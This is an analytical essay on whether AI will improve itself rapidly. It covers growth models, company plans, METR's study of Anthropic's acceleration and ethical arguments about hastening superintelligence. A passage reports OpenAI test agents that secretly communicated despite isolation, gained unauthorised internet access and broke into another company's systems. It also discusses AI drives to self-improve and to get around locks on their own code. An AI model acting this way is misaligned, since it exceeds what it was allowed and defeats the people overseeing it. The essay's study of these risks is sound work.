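Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth than an intelligence explosion requires. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step. Physical resources run out. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power that goes into it.

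Chalmers's defence of steady amplification is thin. He observed that a small difference in ability explains why Alan Turing invented the computer while an average person invented nothing important. This shows that one step up can matter a great deal, but not that each of the next hundred steps will matter as much. Chalmers later said that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on this issue, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

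The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes a more empirical case. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He does not dispute that AI systems will one day do AI research without people, but he argues that fully automated research would still face diminishing returns. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models working without human help succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas coding benchmarks had suggested several hours. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

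That October essay also disputes Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents worked together on hard problems, and the clearest evidence he found was of logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same small gain as the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents and computing power.

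Naam's criticism of λ is fair, but a smaller λ does not automatically mean a smaller r. The historical record mostly constrains the ratio of λ to β. If extra researchers have always helped less than Chan and colleagues assume, the same record of progress implies that ideas have also become harder to find at a slower rate, and r does not change. Naam's criticism implies a smaller r only if a thousand copies of one AI model add less to research than a thousand human researchers did. That is plausible, since copies may all have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and researchers could test it.

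One reply to the sceptics is that Naam's experiments measure what happens when a company adds more copies of the models it has, while the loop would also produce better models. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case better quality could matter more than it does in their formula. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research, like the kind of mathematics at which AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years, rewards persistence and lets a computer check the results.

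The think tank Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from historical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in software. If it does not, Forethought argues, AI could still cause a slower explosion by also improving chip technology and chip production. Naam confined his October essay to software.

Noahpinion also cites Naam's argument that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up. Later evidence weakens this argument. In November 2026 the research organisation METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The acceleration does not settle the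 value of r, because a company can double its pace once by adopting better tools and then stay at the new pace, but it makes the loop harder to dismiss as too weak to notice.

### How much restraint would matter

Suppose that people are nervous about the loop but do not stop it. They let AI researchers use only a share, s, of the computing power available to run them. The effective workforce is then proportional to s × A, and the formula becomes

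growth rate of A = c × (sA)^λ × A^(−β) = c × s^λ × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The share s multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of A. It therefore changes how fast the whole process runs, but not whether the process accelerates.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5, and growth becomes ten times as fast when A^0.2 = 10, which means when software quality has risen 100,000-fold. That takes nearly 17 doublings, each taking about 87 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole process takes about 31 months. If s is cut to a tenth, every doubling takes about four times as long, since 10^0.6 is about 4. The tenfold speed-up still happens, but it takes a little over ten years.

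The table compares this case with Chan and colleagues' averages and with a case in which r is below 1. Each speed-up is relative to that process's starting pace.

| λ | β | r | Time to a tenfold speed-up, full share | Time to a tenfold speed-up, one-tenth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 31 months | about 10 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 17 months | about 36 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | never | never |

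The model assumes that AI systems already do all the research, that the total stock of chips is fixed, and that λ and β never change. It also leaves out the need for experiments, data and time. Chan and colleagues' supplement uses the same formula with the same simplifications, but without s. The equivalent equation in Ord's paper raises the computing power devoted to the loop to the power λ, so s belongs where the example puts it.

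The example and the supplement have similar values of r but imply very different effects from restraint. With λ at 1.40, a tenfold cut in computing power slows everything 25-fold, because 10^1.40 is about 25. The value of r determines whether there is an acceleration, while λ determines how much the cut delays it. Naam criticises the large λ for making an explosion look too easy, but it also makes restraint look unusually powerful. Ord assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. In that case, a tenfold cut can slow the loop by at most a factor of ten.

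If a fixed share s of AI labor goes to AI research, the feedback loop stops only when s = 0. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, so even a tenth of that workforce would be about two million.

Noahpinion similarly argues that halving the pace of AI progress in general might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, and that only a complete halt would prevent one. This overlooks a limit that tightens over time. In the example above, people could hold the growth rate constant by halving the share every time software quality rose eightfold. AI would keep improving, but without accelerating. However, somebody would have to enforce the limit for as long as the loop could run away, and Chalmers doubted that prevention could last indefinitely.

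### Getting there without trying

Companies could reach an explosion by handing research to AI one task at a time. They have already moved from chatbots that produced snippets of code to agents that write whole files, as Anthropic describes. At each stage, a manager only has to decide whether a tool is good enough for the next job. Nobody has to decide to start an explosion, and one could start without anyone noticing. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the first three doublings would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, which might look like an unusually good year to the people involved.

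Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, argues that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice and that critics should not treat it as dangerous in itself, but it supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. However, a company that adopts AI tools gradually can also give up control gradually.

Gradual automation still depends on a long series of human decisions. Someone has to buy the chips, use each improved model to develop the next, let models do more tasks alone, and stop checking some of their output. People could reverse any of these decisions. But Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong. People would then be least informed when making the later decisions, which matter most.

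Competition makes it risky to decide against the next step. A company that holds back while its competitors automate may lose customers and investors, so it can keep going even if its managers would prefer that every company stopped. Vinge argued that governments face the same problem. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

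A race could lead to an intelligence explosion only if people approve the budgets and order or permit the work, and if rivals fail to reach an agreement that each of them can trust. None of them has to want an explosion, but they have to keep choosing the race over the alternatives. Whether a rival's choices make an explosion more likely is a separate question from whether they justify joining the race.

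In the last route, the motive comes from the AI systems themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to improve itself. For example, a chess robot whose only goal was to win would have a reason to improve its program, because a better program would win more games. He argued that such tendencies would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Locking the robot out of its own code might not be enough, since a sufficiently intelligent system would try to get around the lock.

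Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed cognitive enhancement among the "instrumental" goals, which are useful as means to many different ends. He thought an AI system would value enhancement especially highly if its final goals were open-ended and it had a chance to become the first superintelligence. If so, nobody would have to set out to build the single AI in Chalmers's reply that greatly values better AI, because a system with an ordinary commercial task could become that AI.

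The same reasoning can also give an AI system a motive to hold back. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that such a system would want to preserve its goals, since a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. A system unsure of its successor's goals would have a reason not to build it. Yudkowsky stopped in 2002 over much the same problem. How far an AI system improves itself may therefore depend on whether it can work out how to pass on its goals, and it might do so before people do.

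There is some evidence that AI systems use methods that nobody gave them. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up a shared message board during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents also gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues do not mention any attempt by the agents to improve themselves.

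An AI system trying to improve itself would need chips, electricity and access to its own code, and at first people control all of these. They would have to give the system these resources, or guard them so badly that it could take them.

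## Are AI companies pursuing an intelligence explosion, and do they say so?

A few companies own most of the chips and code that an intelligence explosion would need, so whether one could start without anyone pursuing it depends largely on those companies' goals. Their leaders rarely say they want an intelligence explosion, but OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have given dates for automating AI research. Anthropic has already handed much of that research to its own models, though its chief executive calls the last step of the automation dangerous.

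### What the companies say they want

OpenAI has the most specific goal. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, OpenAI wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that any decision to go ahead must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It admitted that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

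OpenAI has therefore committed to building a machine that can do AI research, but has left open whether to use that machine to develop the machine's successors at full speed. That question will be harder to leave open once the machine exists, because OpenAI would have to choose to hold it back while competition gave it a reason not to.

Musk hedges much less. He said in March 2026 that people at xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that each of its Grok models was built by the one before. He said the process was not yet fully automated, but might be by the end of 2026 and would be by 2027 at the latest. He phrased this as a prediction, but it is close to a plan because he owns the company doing the work.

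Anthropic has set no such date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei described a spectrum from mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He said the latter would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

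But Anthropic is moving along that spectrum and expects to go further. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, describes three futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people still set the research directions and judge the results, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends on the supply of computing power. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading into the second. The second future becomes the third when people stop choosing the research directions, and Anthropic treats choosing them as another skill its models may learn.

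Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that his company is moving towards "humanist superintelligence", which would be carefully limited and not highly autonomous. This describes the finished system, and a company could still use heavily automated research to build it.

Google's staff have talked more about what they observe than about what they are aiming for. Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

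### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic uses several measures of what Claude contributes, and they count different things.

| Measure | Result | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines that engineers merged into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude | Leaves out scripts and experimental code; counting those, Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more |
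| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, in the second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day | Measures quantity; Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff's own estimates | About 4 times in March 2026, about 12 times by the autumn | How much more people think they produce with the best internal model than with no AI | People often overestimate this, and the two polls differed in method |
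| Research and development led by Claude | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Work that Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt | People still supervise it |

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, which Chan and colleagues cite, comes closest to measuring the loop, because it counts whole pieces of research work. But it does not show how much faster the research goes.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster research goes when researchers produce more code. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. Every standard economic model he tried then showed that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. For example, if code has a weight of one-third in producing research and the other inputs stay fixed, eight times as much code gives only twice as much research,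 because two is the cube root of eight. If Claude's code is wordier than a person's, the gain is smaller still.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in research, a choice that people still mostly make. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

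Automating one stage of the work also creates pressure to automate the next, whether or not anybody wants a closed loop. At Anthropic, Claude now produces code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though it uses AI heavily. Google's staff use AI to some degree in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, according to a company statement that Chan and colleagues quote. The company's earlier examples of AI improving AI were small. For example, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up the training of the Gemini model by 1 per cent, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an article from The Economist published by Hindustan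 Times.

Then, at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported. This need not be a contradiction. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping progress at its previous rate, in which case it would explain much of the gain without speeding progress up. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu, who had a new model to talk about, may have overstated AI's contribution. Google has not made public anything that shows which explanation is right.

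### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

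METR's central estimate was that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other defensible ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4. It suggested that the estimate for Anthropic may be higher because the company's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

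The acceleration shows up mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. An intelligence explosion could therefore be under way for some time before outsiders saw it in public models.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the removals on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers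 "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons may be true, but the public still has to trust METR about the most important part of the case, including how far any bottlenecks might slow things down.

METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version. METR told reporters that the public version understated how much acceleration was going on, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the autumn, Anthropic was telling investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition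 of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

It is disputed how much of the acceleration comes from AI speeding up its own development and how much from spending on chips. METR was confident that larger training runs did not cause it. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional replies that training is only one use of chips. Anthropic's agents also need them to write code, design experiments and generate data, and every leading company has bought far more computing capacity since METR's baseline period. He calls what METR found "weak recursion", in which a technology helps to make more of itself, as iron tools helped to make iron. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, and he sees almost no evidence of that. He also notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and suspects that people do most of the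 specifying.

His point about chips is compatible with METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, because AI agents may do the extra work while investors pay for them. In the feedback model, better software has to enlarge the research workforce by itself. If most of the growth in that workforce comes from buying chips, progress slows again when spending levels off. METR's study is strong evidence that AI now contributes a lot to making AI, but much weaker evidence that the process could keep itself going.

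Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold. They now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

### Asking for a slowdown while building

Anthropic has asked for a slowdown three times in six months. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company would do little except change who was in front. It also acknowledged that a joint pause would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company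 that quietly carried on could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

On 12 September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. In the November essay he announced three steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had suspended general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, with safety research exempt.

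Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer, and compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He had earlier written that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Two groups tested his proposals on a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland, so their results are not an independent check on his. All the figures are medians or central estimates and assume that the rule holds throughout the period of fastest progress.

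| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Waiting achieves so little because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The six-week delay to pretraining achieves even less because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He considers the waiting period more useful than the delay, partly as practice.

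Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. In October, the company's filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume, and where to draw the line between safety research and capabilities research.

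### Why build what you warn about?

Anthropic builds most of the parts of an intelligence explosion, while its chief executive argues that no company should complete one. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to constrain an explosion, include people who work at AI companies, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In the terms used earlier, these companies are committed to the components and forecast that the components may add up to an explosion, but they give little or no endorsement to the explosion itself.

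WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei giving three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a version of the inevitability argument. Whether that argument is valid is a separate question from whether he believes it.

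Amodei also has a theory of influence, the "race to the top", in which a leading company that adopts responsible practices makes them attractive to customers and recruits, so its competitors copy them. When a candidate joined Anthropic because of such a practice, he would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this works, but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to run the race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

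OpenAI's main reason for automating AI research is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. This is the only stated reason that favours automating AI research itself over merely being ahead, because it treats automation as a means to safety. It works only if safety research keeps up with other AI research, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that it will.

Others think money explains all of this better. Tom's Hardware noted that the June figures on Claude's productivity came days after Anthropic filed to go public, and a market leader gains if its competitors agree to stop. The computer scientist Mark Riedl complained, in a post quoted by Scientific American, that the big companies were all boarding the self-improvement "hype train". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules aimed at frontier labs would suit the few firms that can afford the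 lawyers. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the November essay, eleven days after a listing that had raised 81 billion dollars. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large index added the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

The commercial explanation accounts for why Anthropic keeps building and why its warnings have not put investors off, but it fits the company's history less well. The Economist thought that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere, having worried about AI getting out of control long before there was a share price to protect. Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, which is an odd thing to stress if caution is only advertising. Commercial interest and sincere concern are probably both at work, in proportions that outsiders cannot measure.

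The mix of motives hardly matters for the causal question, because either motive leads a company to automate its research. Sincerity would matter once stopping became expensive, and so far only Anthropic can judge Amodei's promise to stop.

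## Does expecting an intelligence explosion give anyone a reason to bring it about?

Expecting an intelligence explosion doesn't give anyone a reason to cause one unless they also hold some view about what is good or what people owe one another. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone who reasons that an intelligence explosion will probably happen, and that they should therefore help bring it about, makes the same unexplained step.

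Some simple algebra shows what is missing. Let p be the probability that an explosion happens if a particular person stays out of the work. Let V be how much better the world would be with an explosion than without one, so that V is negative if the explosion would be a disaster. If the person joins, the probability changes by Δp and the value by ΔV. To a first approximation, joining does this much good:

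Δp × V + p × ΔV

Whether it is good to make an intelligence explosion more likely depends on whether an explosion would be better than no explosion, not on how likely people expect it to be. A confident forecast also leaves less room to raise the probability. If it is already 0.9, nobody can add more than 0.1.

The more likely an intelligence explosion is, the more valuable it is to make it go better. But people can do that by doing safety research, writing laws or making emergency plans. A high probability of an explosion is therefore a reason to care about it, but justifying an attempt to bring one about takes a further argument.

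People have offered three such arguments. The first is that V is huge because superintelligence would save so many lives. The second is that Δp is nearly zero because somebody will build the machines anyway, so careful people can only improve matters by joining. The third is that V is positive even if the machines replace us.

### The cost of waiting

The most appealing reason to want superintelligence soon is that people are dying now:

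1. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.
2. Superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.
3. Every day of delay therefore costs a great many lives.
4. Hurrying would save more than it puts at risk.
5. So people ought to hasten superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion is the quickest way to get it.

Though nobody disputes the death toll, the claim that superintelligence could prevent most of the deaths assumes that people keep control of it and that better research can overcome ageing. Neither assumption follows from the forecast of an explosion. But the argument depends mostly on whether hurrying would save more lives than it risks. Nick Bostrom has made that comparison twice, with results that look contradictory.

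*Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from an idea that seems to make speed overwhelmingly important. An advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people, so starlight that shines on empty space today is going to waste. If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

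Yet Bostrom concludes that someone who accepts this should put safety before speed. If people could use the stars for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, roughly humanity's average loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk by one point is worth an even longer delay. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so on this view even a tiny gain in safety outweighs it.

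This calculation takes what philosophers call an impersonal view, which gives people who might live in the future as much weight as people alive now. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that someone with this view must balance safety against speed, because the technology helps people alive today only if it arrives before they die.

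He works out that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the average life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent.

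The highest acceptable risk of 97 per cent depends heavily on how long people would live and how much they value later years. It would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years. Even with the full 1,400 years, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44 per cent if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year of their lives, a discount rate he treats as medium.

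The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial, since people could wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everybody, and that the risk falls by a tenth of its current value every year. Bostrom's model then gives these results for different launch dates:

| Launch | Risk at launch | Average remaining life of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
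|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9 years | 19% | about 910 years | 81% |
| After 50 years | 0.3% | about 430 years | 99.7% |
| Never | none | 40 years | no launch to survive |

For people alive today, the best launch date is a little over nine years away. After that, the yearly fall in the launch risk no longer makes up for the people who die during the year. Someone who also counts future generations should wait longer. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Between year 9 and year 50 the risk falls by 19 points, which would justify a delay of more than 190 million years and takes only 41 years. Even on that view people should not wait forever, because other disasters could destroy humanity in the meantime. If those carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best date in this example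 would be about 38 years away.

So the two papers are compatible. They use the same facts about AI but make different assumptions about whose interests count, and that difference alone moves the best date from 9 years to 38. A forecast of an intelligence explosion cannot settle whose interests should count.

Bostrom also assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population, so his model overstates deaths in the first years of a delay about threefold. Using the real rate in the formula moves the best date from 9 years away to about 20. People alive today will die at higher rates as they age, so the right answer for them is somewhere in between.

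Bostrom also recognises that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He therefore uses a formula in which extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. This lengthens the best delays somewhat without changing the overall pattern.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this still misrepresents what people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he predicts that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

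The objection about consent is the strongest, because it applies even if Bostrom's numbers are right. A patient who chooses dangerous surgery risks only their own life, but a company that launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including people with little to gain from haste. Bostrom himself points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

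He has said that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated ethics. In the online discussion of the paper he called it one "caucus" in a "moral parliament", meaning that it would have some influence but would not decide alone. He also writes that his analysis implies no particular policy on its own. These points are a fair defence of the paper, but anyone who uses it as a reason to hurry has to say what the other ethical views imply about hurrying.

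Even if it is right, Bostrom's analysis only partly supports an intelligence explosion. He expects safety research to go fastest just after people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because researchers can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An explosion that nobody could interrupt would pass quickly through the period when waiting is most valuable. Somebody persuaded by Bostrom's model should therefore want fast progress up to AGI, followed by firm limits on how fast the loop of AI improving AI can run.

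### "Somebody will build it anyway"

Vinge, Worley and Dario Amodei have all used versions of the inevitability argument. In full, it runs:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever careful people decide.
2. The outcome will be better if careful people take part in building it.
3. Their taking part will not bring it about sooner or make the race more reckless.
4. So careful people may take part, and perhaps should.

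The premise that nobody can stop it is the one that people defend most often. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, disputes it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that seem valuable and that people have nevertheless developed much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.
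- Researchers who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
- Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and there was no explicit agreement between countries to hold back. A scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

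Economic pressure to develop a technology is also weaker than people assume, even when nobody is holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that declined to clone people gave its rivals no decisive advantage. The closest military parallel is the atomic bomb, which people did build, although non-proliferation agreements have since limited how many countries have one. Most of Grace's examples are also only delays. The strep A trials, for example, eventually resumed.

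But a delay is enough to defeat the usual form of the argument. Somebody may well build superintelligence eventually, but it does not follow that this will happen this decade or that nobody can change the date. Grace argues that even a delay of a year or two would be valuable, because safety researchers would get more done, political relations might improve, and the public might change its mind and demand more time.

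Whether the premise is true also depends on how many people it covers. A single researcher can truthfully say that the work would go on without them, but a thousand leading researchers who each say so might be wrong as a group, since the work might slow down a lot if they all left. Grace similarly argues that if the United States would restrict AI but is afraid to because of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

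She also questions whether the situation is a race at all. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build, and building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance, d, that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units. The best choice depends on d:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Payoff from building if the rival builds | Payoff from holding back if the rival builds | Payoff from building if the rival holds back | Payoff from holding back if the rival holds back | Best choice |
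|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −10 | 7 | 0 | Build whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 | Copy the rival |
| 95% | −10.5 | −10 | −10 | 0 | Hold back whatever the rival does |

With these payoffs, building is always better when d is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better when d is above 90 per cent. In between, each player wants to do what the other does, so two players who could convince each other that they would hold back would both do so without a treaty to enforce it. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, so the thresholds mean nothing in themselves. The game does show that "they are racing, so we must race" holds only if the danger is small enough, and that even then two players who both build end up worse off than two who both hold back.

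In an ordinary arms race, one side can at least come out ahead, but Grace's later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), adds that the AI itself may ultimately win an AI race.

### What a careful team adds to a race

Even if nobody can stop the work, the argument still needs the premise that careful people improve the outcome by joining. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that can test this premise. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

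Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

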